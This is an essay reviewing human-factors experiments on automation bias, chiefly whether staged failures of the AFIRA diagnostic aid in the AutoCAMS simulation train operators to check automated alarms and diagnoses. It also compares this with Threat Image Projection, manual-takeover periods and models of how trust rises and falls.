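The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It detected the fourteenth but misdiagnosed it.

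Bahner and colleagues measured watchfulness by counting how many times a minute each person opened a reading during the last two minutes before a fault, when AFIRA was showing no alarm. They counted an omission error if AFIRA missed a fault and the person did not switch on the alarm mode before one of the cabin's parameters had gone beyond the outer limit of its target range. They gave only percentages for these errors, but the percentages fit the following counts:

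| | Practised with misses | Information-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.06 | 14.43 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |
| Needed readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

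The last two rows give the averages for all 23 people, because the groups did not differ noticeably.

The difference in watchfulness is only just statistically significant (p is about 0.049), so its true size is very uncertain. The results for the first missed fault are stronger evidence. Eight of ten people made errors in one group, against two of eleven in the other, and a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if practice made no difference.

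The extra clicks may not explain why people caught the fault. The information-only group opened a reading about every four seconds, compared with about every three seconds in the other group. Yet eight out of ten of its members overlooked a fault that was pushing the cabin out of its safe range. Bahner and colleagues also found that people who caught the first missed fault had not checked significantly more beforehand than people who overlooked it.

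With so few people, that comparison could easily have missed a real difference. But practice with misses may also have changed what people looked for. A trainee who has twice learned that a fault went by without an alarm knows that a drifting reading can mean trouble even when AFIRA shows nothing. Someone who has only heard a warning might see the same reading and assume the system will correct it.

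### One real miss taught the same lesson

The information-only group overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed far more often than the second. Most likely, they learned from the first one what the others had already learned in training. A fault in AutoCAMS does not clear up by itself, so the people who overlooked the first one presumably found out later that AFIRA had failed.

The thirteenth fault was probably no easier to spot than the tenth, because people who had practised with misses overlooked both equally often. But that comparison rests on only two errors for each fault.

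Also, two of the 23 people are missing from the first comparison and three from the second, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. If all three people missing from the second comparison belonged to the information-only group and overlooked the fault, that group's error rate would have been five out of 12, or 42%. This would still be much lower than the 80% for the first missed fault, but higher than the rate among people who had practised.

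A single real miss during ordinary work apparently helped about as much as two staged misses with feedback, which is consistent with the first-failure effect.

Failure practice is useful even though people learn the lesson without it, because it lets an operator see the automation miss a fault for the first time when the miss can do no harm. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, the first missed fault could cause an accident, and an operator whose equipment rarely misses anything may meet only one in her career.

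### Why the diagnoses still went unchecked

While AFIRA was still working perfectly in the test, both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. When it gave the false diagnosis, 17 of the 23 people followed it.

This result is strong evidence that people learned a narrow lesson. By then everyone had worked through two missed faults in the previous hour or so, and those who had practised with misses had encountered four in all. If seeing an aid miss faults also made people doubt its diagnoses, that effect should have appeared here.

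It also makes the comparison of commission errors less informative. Both groups had recently seen AFIRA fail by the time of the false diagnosis, so they differed less in their experience of its failures. The comparison of checking avoids this problem because it uses only the nine faults before AFIRA's first failure in the test.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If the groups had 12 and 11 people, even nine commission errors in the information-only group against four in the other would not have been statistically significant. The almost equal split of errors between the groups makes a large benefit unlikely.

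The trainees' behaviour makes sense given what they had seen. During practice, AFIRA raised an alarm for eight faults out of ten and correctly diagnosed all eight. A trainee going by this record would conclude that its alarms were 80% reliable and its diagnoses 100% reliable. She would then watch the cabin more closely but keep accepting the diagnoses, as the group did on average.

In the original experiment, by contrast, people learned to check diagnoses because some were false, but they had no reason to doubt the alarm. Both groups of trainees seem to have learned fairly accurately from their practice, but it gave them a misleading picture of an aid that could fail in both ways.

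Bahner and colleagues use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. They consider it desirable because people who can tell a weak function from a strong one can put their effort where it is needed. It is inconvenient for trainers, however, because every function needs its own lesson.

How people handled one job also did not predict how they handled the other. People who followed the false diagnosis had been no less watchful between alarms than those who caught it, and had overlooked no more of the faults the automation missed. But they had checked diagnoses less, opening 49% of the readings they needed over the first nine faults, compared with 89% for the six people who later caught the false diagnosis. As in the founding experiment, some of those who followed the false diagnosis (about 20%) had opened all the readings that proved it wrong.

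Researchers often treat omission and commission errors as two results of automation bias, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* does. Bahner and colleagues conclude that the two errors are independent. This seems too strong for a sample of 23 people, which could easily be too small to show a weak link between them. But their results do suggest that trainers cannot count on training against one error to prevent the other.

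### When distrust does spread

An older pair of experiments suggests the opposite. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked people who were supervising a simulated industrial process how much they trusted its automation. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced their trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the whole system's performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent component in the same system or to other systems.

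AFIRA looks like a single component with two functions, so Muir and Moray's finding suggests that people who see it miss a fault should also doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues note that their own results contrast with this.

The two findings may not conflict, because they come from different measures. Muir and Moray's finding about spreading concerns people's ratings of trust, while Bahner and colleagues recorded which readings people opened. An operator could trust AFIRA a little less in general after a miss and still not open any more readings when it displays a diagnosis. Similarly, the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment regained much of their trust in AFIRA after an early failure but kept up their extra checking.

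Perhaps it also matters whether people see detecting a fault and identifying it as belonging together. AFIRA's alarm and its diagnosis appear at the same moment, but operators learn separate procedures for the two jobs, so they may think of the alarm and the diagnosis as different tools.

Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, wrote that it was unresolved whether people who use a system with several independent automated parts judge each part separately or judge the system as a whole. For example, a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, might fail while its other automated features still work.

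If distrust spread from one function to others, trainers could stage one kind of failure and get some protection against the rest, but people might also come to doubt functions that work well. In AutoCAMS, at least, trainers can't count on that protection.

### Testing both kinds of failure after both kinds of practice

A later experiment directly compared practice with misses and practice with false diagnoses, which neither the founding experiment nor its companion had done. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system that could repair its own faults. One group trained with a fully reliable system, another with one prone to misdiagnosing faults, and the third with one prone to missing them. One week later, they all worked with the system for three hours and met both kinds of failure.

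The people who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when the system gave a false diagnosis. This agrees with Bahner and colleagues' result, and it came from a larger sample and a longer gap between training and test. Practice with misses may have made the problem worse, because people could learn to trust the diagnoses of a system that sometimes fails to notice a fault but names the right cause whenever it does notice one. Bahner and colleagues found no sign of this, as people who had practised with misses followed the false diagnosis about as often as the others. But three quarters of people were already making the error, so there wasn't much room for it to become more common.

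A trainer would most want to know whether people who had practised with false diagnoses followed fewer of them a week later than people who had trained with the fully reliable system. The result for the people who trained with misses shows that they had not learned to check diagnoses, but it does not show how much practice with false diagnoses would have helped.

Training also left the groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test, apparently because every group spent three hours with the same failures.

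The experiment found many more errors from automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) found something similar with a decision aid. People diagnosed problems in a simulation of environmental process control. Some had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, while a control group worked without one. Then, without warning, the aid gave some of its users wrong advice and the others no advice.

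While the aid was right, people diagnosed problems faster and more accurately and found the work less demanding. When it failed, speed, accuracy and workload all got worse. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, while people who got no advice took longer. Wickens and colleagues conclude that wrong advice is the more serious kind of failure, and recommend that aids show when their advice is less certain.

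Missing advice in that experiment was probably easier to handle than a miss in AutoCAMS. People who get no advice can still see that they have a diagnosis to make, so they start on it themselves, whereas an operator whose alarm doesn't come on has no such prompt. This may be why the first missed fault caught out 80% of Bahner and colleagues' information-only group, about as many as later followed the false diagnosis. False diagnoses are probably the greater danger once people know there is a fault, but an unexpected miss can be just as hard to catch.

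### Which failures should trainers stage?

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training should cover every function of the aid and how each can fail. This follows naturally from their results, but they did not test it. Nobody in their experiment, the founding experiment or the 45-person experiment practised with both misses and false diagnoses. Trainees who practise with both might learn to check for both, or might learn each lesson less well because they get less practice with it. They might also conclude that the aid is useless. A fourth group that practised with both kinds of failure would have helped to show which of these happens.

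None of these experiments staged a false alarm, in which an aid reports a fault when there is none. They also didn't stage wrong recommendations. AFIRA recommends steps for managing each fault, and it could name the right cause but recommend the wrong steps. If lessons are as specific as they seem, practice with false diagnoses might not teach an operator to question the recommended steps.

If there is time to practise only one kind of failure, the case for false diagnoses is somewhat stronger when operators act on the aid's advice many times a day. Each piece of advice gives them an obvious moment to check, and the check can be short. In the 2012 experiment, students who had seen one false diagnosis were still opening nearly all the necessary readings two hours later.

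It is less clear that practice could keep people looking for misses over a long shift. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Industry therefore uses alarms to detect rare faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Bahner and colleagues' test had a fault about every seven minutes, whereas a plant may run for weeks without one. An independent second alarm might protect people there better than practice would, and Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary.

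Bainbridge objected to training with simulated failures because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about. The most harmful failure may be one that nobody imagined. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave if it happened. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She still saw a use for simulators, because they can give people experience of rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not.

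This objection applies only partly to failure practice, because the practice aims to teach people to check, and a habit of checking can catch faults they never practised. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the extra watchfulness came before the faults occurred, so it can't have been a learned response to a particular fault.

But the habit of checking only helps if the readings show that something is wrong. Suppose a broken sensor supplies both the aid and the operator's display. The aid would give a false diagnosis, and the operator would check it against a reading that agrees with it. To catch the mistake, she would have to understand the system well enough to notice that the reading does not fit with the others. Practice with ordinary false diagnoses might make her more confident that a matching reading means the diagnosis is correct.

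An experiment on training for process control supports Bainbridge's preference for general strategies, at least for new faults. Drill and practice made people better at diagnosing faults they had already met, but training in how to divide their attention and keep track of the state of the system helped them diagnose unfamiliar ones. The experiment did not stage failures of an aid, so it does not show whether combining this training with staged failures would work well. A reasonable programme might first teach people how the system behaves, then stage at least one failure of each function so that they get used to applying that knowledge when the aid is wrong.

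## Does the protection last for weeks, and can it be renewed?

Nobody seems to have shown that failure practice still makes people check an automated aid a month later. Manzey and colleagues, and Bahner and colleagues in their companion experiment, tested people within hours of the failure they had experienced. The 45-person experiment waited a week, but by then the people who had practised with misses were very ready to accept a false diagnosis.

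A real aid may go much longer than that between failures. If an aid gives ten diagnoses a day and one in a thousand is wrong, its operator would see a false diagnosis about once every 100 working days. The 20 correct diagnoses in Manzey and colleagues' longest session would equal two days of the operator's work.

A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that the effects of training last. Forty people trained for three hours on a process-control simulation that let them choose among six levels of automation. The automation was always right for some of them and 50% reliable for others. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either perfect or 60% reliable. The reliability they experienced in training made little difference to their performance or complacency. Both groups became complacent when the automation was perfect in the test.

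The experiment had only about ten people for each combination of training and test, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But automation that is only 50% reliable is far harsher training than any trainer would stage, and a few hours with automation that worked well seem to have removed most of its effect.

Trust can recover even faster. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment, 20 people's trust in the automation fell after its first failure but was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. The students Manzey and colleagues tested kept checking after much of their trust had returned, so recovering trust doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. But it does make it risky to assume that one bad experience in training will protect someone for a year.

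Trainers will therefore probably have to repeat the practice with failures. The best evidence on how to do that comes from research on other tasks, mainly searching for rare objects, screening luggage and sharing a job with automation.

### Why people miss rare things

An aid's failures are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things even when that is their only task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

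A grant summary on Grantome, an online database of research grants, describes the same rise in misses among professionals who screen cervical smears, airport baggage and mammograms.

People seem to change their behaviour in two ways when targets are rare. They find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting anything (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). They also stop searching sooner when an image contains no target.

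Demanding more evidence is partly reasonable. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. If half of all bags contain weapons, there is an 80% chance that this one does. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, the chance is only about 4%. Similarly, if an aid is nearly always right, a slightly odd reading behind its diagnosis is probably harmless. This reasoning doesn't justify the errors in AutoCAMS, where the readings plainly contradicted the false diagnosis.

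Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation. They argued that people searching for rare targets get into a rhythm of quick "no" answers, and often notice a mistake as soon as they have made it. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of these errors. But in three later experiments with realistic luggage images, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct an answer or had to confirm it.

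In experiments from 2007 by Wolfe's group, people searched simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives, and they missed considerably more when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Several remedies failed, but interrupting the search with brief retraining periods worked. In these periods, weapons were common and people learned after each bag whether they had been right. Afterwards they kept searching well for a time, although weapons were rare again and they got no feedback.

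Feedback can also do harm. In the later luggage experiments, people who got no feedback after each image were less affected by how rare the targets were than people who did. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback from an aid may affect its operator in the same way, since each time AFIRA reports a successful repair, the operator sees that its diagnosis was right and that checking it made no difference.

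None of Wolfe's participants had an aid, so applying these results to aids is an inference. A short session in which the aid fails often, with immediate feedback, might restore an operator's checking for a while. Even if it did, the experiments tested the benefit only over a stretch of searching in the laboratory, not over months of work.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports can give security screeners more practice with rare events during their ordinary work. A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether it needs a search. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener should respond as she would to a real weapon. The software then displays a message that the threat was fictional or, if she overlooked it, that she missed it.

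The principle predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that many airports now use threat image projection software to measure how well screeners detect threats. British regulations provide for its use in screening cabin baggage. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater familiarity with threats, motivation and vigilance among the software's benefits. QinetiQ, a defence and security company, manages the images for the British scheme, so its claims need independent support.

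There is little evidence that the software makes screeners better at finding real threats. The US aviation authority recognised early on that this needed testing. Maguire and Dunn planned to test whether the projected threats improve and maintain screeners' detection of homemade bombs, and Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned to compare screeners' performance on fictional and real threat images. Both documents describe tests but report no results.

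The software's records can't answer the question, because they show how often screeners find fictional threats, and a screener's score could rise just from learning to recognise the pictures in the library. More convincing evidence would come from comparing how often screeners at checkpoints with and without the software find test weapons that inspectors carry through in real bags.

The records show that planted threats don't keep everyone alert. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection of threats projected by software fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection might have fallen further without the software, but the study had no comparison to test this.

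Like failure practice, Threat Image Projection has people meet staged events on the job and find out how they did. But no automated aid fails, because a basic X-ray machine only displays the bag and gives no advice for the screener to trust too much. The nearest equivalent to a projected threat in AutoCAMS is a miss, where something is wrong and no alarm draws attention to it.

Some screeners do work with a decision aid. The system in Maguire and Dunn's plan detects possible explosives automatically, and the screener has to tell genuine threats from harmless bags that set off the alarm. A fictional bomb that sets off the alarm would test whether she wrongly overrules the machine. To test whether she relies on it too much, the software would have to insert a fictional bomb that the machine does not flag. This would give her practice with automation failures during live work, but the evaluations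 planned for Threat Image Projection do not show whether it would be effective.

### Giving the job back for ten minutes

People may also become more watchful if they do the automated job themselves for a while, without any staged failure. The clearest evidence is Mouloua and colleagues' 1993 experiment, in which people took over the automated gauges for ten minutes. Two other publications appear to report the same experiment, so all three probably count as one piece of evidence. They are a more detailed conference paper by Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn in Morrison's (1993) collection *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, and Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's (1996) *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

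Eighteen people without pilot training worked for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges from the automation. In another, only those whose monitoring had so far fallen below a set standard did so. A control group's gauges stayed automated throughout.

During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught only about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that could take over the gauges caught significantly more than the control group. The conference paper gives an average of about 62% for them, which is most likely their detection rate. Giving manual work only to people who were monitoring badly worked about as well as giving it to everybody. Selecting people this way could save time in a workplace, but with about six people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a small difference between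 the two methods.

Professional pilots showed the same pattern, with higher detection rates. Eight pilots caught about 70% of faults when they monitored the gauges by hand, but about 55% of its failures when they supervised the automation. In another experiment, pilots who briefly returned to monitoring the gauges by hand also did better afterwards than pilots who didn't.

The benefit faded with time. The researchers therefore gave another group two turns with the gauges, one in the second session and one in the third. Detection stayed significantly better than it had been before the first turn. They concluded that repeated turns could sustain the benefit, and that a higher standard of monitoring would need more frequent turns. But the experiment lasted only about two hours, so it doesn't show whether a turn every week or every month would be enough.

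It is unclear why this works. Monitoring the gauges by hand might give people a better feel for the system, or it might just show them more faults. If the schedule was the same as in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's gauge experiments, someone monitoring by hand had to handle eight times as many faults as someone supervising automation that was 87.5% reliable. The period of manual monitoring may therefore have worked partly like Wolfe's retraining periods.

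Switching too often may itself harm performance. In another experiment in Morrison, people could hand a steering task to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Their performance got worse as the number of switches rose, but these results were preliminary, and people who were struggling may have switched more often. In a separate experiment, 24 people showed no drop in performance after returning to manual control.

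Taking a job back from automation is closer to the AutoCAMS experiments than Threat Image Projection is, because people supervise automation that actually misses faults. But they never see a staged failure, and the measured benefit is in catching the faults it misses. An operator could diagnose every tenth fault by hand before seeing AFIRA's answer, which might maintain the skill she needs to check it. However, nobody in the experiments on taking a job back checked a diagnosis, and practice with misses did not make Bahner and colleagues' trainees check diagnoses more.

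### What is wrong with planting failures in live work?

The most serious objection is safety, and the risk depends on which failure is staged. To stage a miss in a running plant, an engineer would have to hold back an alarm for a real fault, which would be reckless. Staging a false diagnosis also requires a real fault, and it delays the repair even if the software blocks the wrong order before it reaches the plant. A false alarm is the least dangerous, because the readings remain accurate and the operator can check them to see that nothing is wrong. But none of the core experiments staged a false alarm, so nobody knows whether it would teach people to check a diagnosis.

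Threat Image Projection largely avoids this danger because it adds a harmless, fictional weapon to the image without changing the bag, and the screener can look at the true image once the system reveals the fake. Most industrial aids have no such simple way to fake a problem, because false readings would hide the plant's real state from the person responsible for it.

Operators may also object to being deceived. An employer can tell them that it will plant failures without saying when, and screeners already know about the practice because they get a message after every fictional threat. But operators who know about planted failures may treat a real one as a test. If an aid gives one false diagnosis in 1,000 and the employer plants another ten, about ten of every eleven failures an operator meets will be staged. A sensible rule would require operators to treat every failure as real until the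 system reveals that it was planted.

People may also learn to spot the fakes. Researchers found visible flaws in about one in six projected threat images, though the flaws had only a small effect on detection. They recommended using moderately complex bags to make the images more realistic. A fake failure of a diagnostic aid would also have to be convincing, because an operator who can recognise one will learn to check only when something looks staged.

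A dozen planted failures a year would give managers too little data to judge individual operators reliably. An operator who caught ten of the 12 would have a detection rate of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 98%. For this reason, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling a large number of results. It also recommends a large library of representative threats. Operators would have good reason to resent being appraised on so few failures, though they might accept the same failures as practice.

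A convincing library costs money to build and keep up to date, and every planted failure takes up working time. Airports can spread the cost over many screeners who do the same job, but a plant with six operators and its own control system can't. A short simulator session every few months would suit such a plant better. It could include misses and false diagnoses without endangering anyone or deceiving the operators during their shifts. But people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may check more carefully there than at work.

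## Why might meeting a failure work when a warning does not?

A failure in training probably works because it makes people check thoroughly for a while, and thorough checking then becomes routine, but nobody has tested this directly. Everyone in the core experiments heard that the aid could fail, so not knowing this can't explain why the information-only groups checked less. Experiencing a failure may have lowered people's trust, changed how likely they thought a failure was, started a habit of checking, or taught them what a wrong diagnosis looks like.

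### Trust that falls fast and recovers slowly

Manzey and colleagues explain complacency with two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis by the aid slightly raises the operator's trust, so she puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is nearly always right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and she skips more. They compare this with "learned carelessness", from Luedtke and Moebus's work on modelling how operators think. In the other loop, a failure lowers her trust and she checks more. Manzey and colleagues assumed that one failure has a much stronger effect than one success.

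On this account, a warning is weak because it sets off neither loop. The information-only trainees heard a warning about failures and then saw a series of correct diagnoses, each giving them a reason to take the warning less seriously.

A simple rule shows how the loops could interact. Let T be an operator's trust, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

$$T \rightarrow T + a(1 - T) \quad \text{after a correct diagnosis}$$

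$$T \rightarrow T - bT \quad \text{after a failure}$$

If a is 0.04, each correct diagnosis closes 4% of the gap between her present trust and complete trust. If b is 0.3, a failure removes 30% of the trust she has. Starting from 0.8, one failure takes her to 0.56:

| Correct diagnoses since then | Trust after one failure | Trust without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
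| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

This is an illustration, not a fit to anyone's data. The values of a and b are set to reproduce Manzey and colleagues' rough figure of 20 correct diagnoses. The rule also matches a pattern in the students' trust ratings that it wasn't built to match. The operator who saw a failure returns to her starting level of trust but doesn't catch up with one who saw no failure. However, the rule makes the second drop in trust as large as the first (0.24 each time), whereas the students' second drop was smaller.

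Part of the imbalance between failures and successes comes from surprise. Someone who trusts an aid at 0.8 expects it to be right, so a failure surprises her more than a success does. Even if failures and successes had equal weight (a and b both 0.04), it would take about four correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. At that level of trust, it would take 20 only if people also gave failures extra weight, although surprise alone would explain more of the imbalance if they started out trusting the aid almost completely.

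A bigger problem is that the rule assumes trust alone decides how much people check, so two groups with equal trust should check equally. Manzey and colleagues describe the students who saw an early failure as having regained their initial trust by the end of the session. They should then have been checking about as much as the other students did at the start, but they checked more than the others throughout. The evidence against the rule is thin, since both groups checked nearly everything, but it suggests that something besides trust kept their checking higher.

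A different result from the same paper fits the first loop better. In the experiment that compared three versions of AFIRA, students checked simple and moderately complex faults almost completely. They checked less on the most complex faults, where they had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The students whose version carried out the repair itself skipped the most checks, mainly these interventions. This is what one would expect if people save effort on the checks that take the most effort. Manzey and colleagues point out another possible explanation. These students never had to intervene by hand after ordering a repair, and may have carried that over into their checks.

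### Do people fail to believe the warning?

Perhaps the warning never changed what the trainees expected. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Presumably they know that the equipment can fail, but knowing this has little effect on what they expect.

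However, people can expect an aid to fail often and still follow it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research she did with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a computer flight simulation, tracking a target, watching gauges and responding to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of error, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

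Afterwards, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Yet on average they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students' estimates show that a low opinion of an aid isn't enough to make someone check it. They don't show what the warning alone had led the students to expect, because the students gave them at the end, after using the aid for more than an hour. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, so that feeling may be closer to the cause of the problem.

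The same experiment suggests that meeting failures isn't always enough. A dozen weren't enough for these students, probably because they didn't notice most of them. A gauge that went into the red returned to a safe value by itself after ten seconds, much as in the 1993 experiments and unlike a fault in AutoCAMS.

The description-experience gap, the difference in how people respond to odds they read about and odds they learn by experience, doesn't obviously explain why warnings are weak. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the gap may apply to automation too. But in choices between gambles, people usually give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its odds, and too little when they learn the odds by trying. If people responded to automated aids the same way, a warning should make them more careful than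 experience does. It may matter more that the information-only trainees received a warning with no number attached and then saw a run of perfect diagnoses.

Some warnings do work. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) had people do a simulated air traffic control task with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. The researchers used instructions alone to set how reliable people expected the automation to be, and timed the miss for when that expectation was either high or low. People caught the miss more often when they expected low reliability, and they also trusted the automation less at those times.

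This is good evidence against the idea that only experience can change how people watch. But the warning may have worked because people knew when the aid was more likely to fail and could pay closer attention then. The AutoCAMS trainees in the core experiments heard only that the aid might fail at any time, so they would have had to pay attention constantly. Bowden and colleagues also staged a miss, so their result may not carry over to false diagnoses. Trust still rose as people worked with the automation before the failure, so its growing record of success worked against even a useful warning.

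### How long should one failure change a belief?

If a failure works by changing what people expect, the change has to last. A reanalysis by Strickland and colleagues gives some idea of how long it might. It covered three experiments in which students classified ships on a map with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed without notice during most of the experiments, falling as low as 30%. The researchers compared eight models of how the 240 students in the analysis might have formed their estimates.

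The model that did best overall is a relative of the trust rule above. It uses the delta rule, in which people move their estimate r part of the way towards what just happened:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \alpha \,(c - r)$$

Here c is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. This is the trust rule with a and b equal. In the winning model, people keep two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart, which suggests that the adviser may have changed.

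The average slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the experiment, and the average fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44. Suppose someone's estimate is 0.8 and the adviser makes a mistake. With a slow rate of 0.03, her estimate falls only to about 0.78. With a fast rate of 0.35, it falls to 0.52, but two correct answers bring it back to 0.80. A single failure therefore lowers the estimate either slightly or briefly, which would not explain why students who saw AFIRA fail once were still checking more after 20 correct diagnoses.

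These students did not ignore what they were told, either. In one of the three experiments, the researchers said at the start that the adviser had been right 90% of the time. According to the winning model, people's estimates of its accuracy began at roughly 80%, so they expected more mistakes than the instructions implied.

There are limits to how far these findings carry over. The students had nothing else to do, and Strickland and colleagues suspect that busy operators may stop updating their estimates and fall back on old ones. The experiments also measured people's opinions of the adviser, not how much they checked it. People differed a lot too. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, 7% to 47%, depending on the condition, were best described by a model in which they learned nothing. Some of them were probably not trying. But if some trainees really don't revise their opinion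 of an aid when it fails, failure practice that relies on changing opinions would not help them.

### Checking out of habit

Habit would explain why the students kept checking after their trust came back. By then, they may have opened every reading as their usual response to an alarm.

Habit may also explain the results of the information-only groups. Strickland and colleagues mention a computer model of learning from which Farrell and Lewandowsky argued that complacency can come from operators learning not to respond while automation is present. A trainee whose aid works perfectly has an hour to learn that she needn't do anything, and a staged failure interrupts that learning.

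If checking is a habit, trainers might be able to start it by making people check, without any failure. Skitka tried something close to this in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs as 96 crews. The simulation was the same, with six opportunities for each kind of error. One group of crews got the usual training and heard that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. Another group heard that they *must* check. A third also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them, and how to avoid them. Half of the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

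| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a difference, and the order to check didn't help significantly. Teaching people about the errors cut commission errors by about a third, but these crews still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

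Ordering people to check evidently doesn't make checking a habit. Nobody made sure that the students obeyed, and those who ignored the order probably learned that nothing bad happened. So the experiment doesn't rule out habit as the explanation. It suggests that people have to check many times to form the habit, and a failure may be an effective way to get them to start.

Habit explains the clicks better than it explains the errors. Someone who opens readings out of routine may not take in what they show. If failure practice only built a routine, many people who had been through it would be expected to make this error. Only two students who had seen an early failure followed the final false diagnosis, which is too few to tell whether the practice did more than build a routine.

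### Learning what a wrong diagnosis looks like

Failure practice may also teach a skill. The AutoCAMS trainees had already spent hours diagnosing faults by hand, so they knew what a leaking valve looked like, but they had never seen a confident diagnosis next to readings that contradicted it. Someone who has seen that once may recognise it faster the next time, without opening any more readings than before.

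This would explain why the lessons were so narrow. If the people who practised with misses had lost trust in AFIRA generally, they should also have checked its diagnoses more, unless they trusted its alarm and its diagnoses separately. But skill can't be the full explanation, because in the founding experiment people who had met false diagnoses did open more of the needed readings.

Research on learning from one's own mistakes gives a reason to expect broader lessons from meeting a failure. In error management training, people explore a new task with little guidance, and the trainer encourages them to treat mistakes as useful. The alternative is to guide them through the task so that they make as few mistakes as possible. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 people and found that people given error management training did better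 by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was larger after training (0.56) than during it, and largest when the later task had a different structure from the practised one (0.80).

*Self-regulatory processes in error management training* reports an experiment in which 110 students learned a computer program either by avoiding mistakes or by making them. Those who avoided mistakes did better during the training, but those who made them did better on new kinds of tasks, so a trainer who judged the methods by performance during training would choose the wrong one.

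That is nearly the opposite of what happened in AutoCAMS, where practice with one kind of failure did little to prepare trainees for another. But the two kinds of training differ. In failure practice, the aid makes the mistake, and the trainee makes one only if she follows it. AutoCAMS trainees also lacked the two ingredients that Keith and Frese identified as effective, free exploration and encouragement to see errors as useful. Adding these might help failure practice carry over to other kinds of failure, but this is a guess.

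Keith and Frese, in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, examined two ways making mistakes could help: through controlling one's emotions and through metacognition, which means keeping track of one's own thinking. Metacognition may also be relevant to Skitka's result, since the only training that helped her students told them about a weakness of their own. The most valuable lesson of a staged failure may be about the trainee more than the aid. An operator who orders the wrong repair on AFIRA's advice learns that she can be fooled, while one who spots the mistake learns only that AFIRA can be wrong, which she had already heard.

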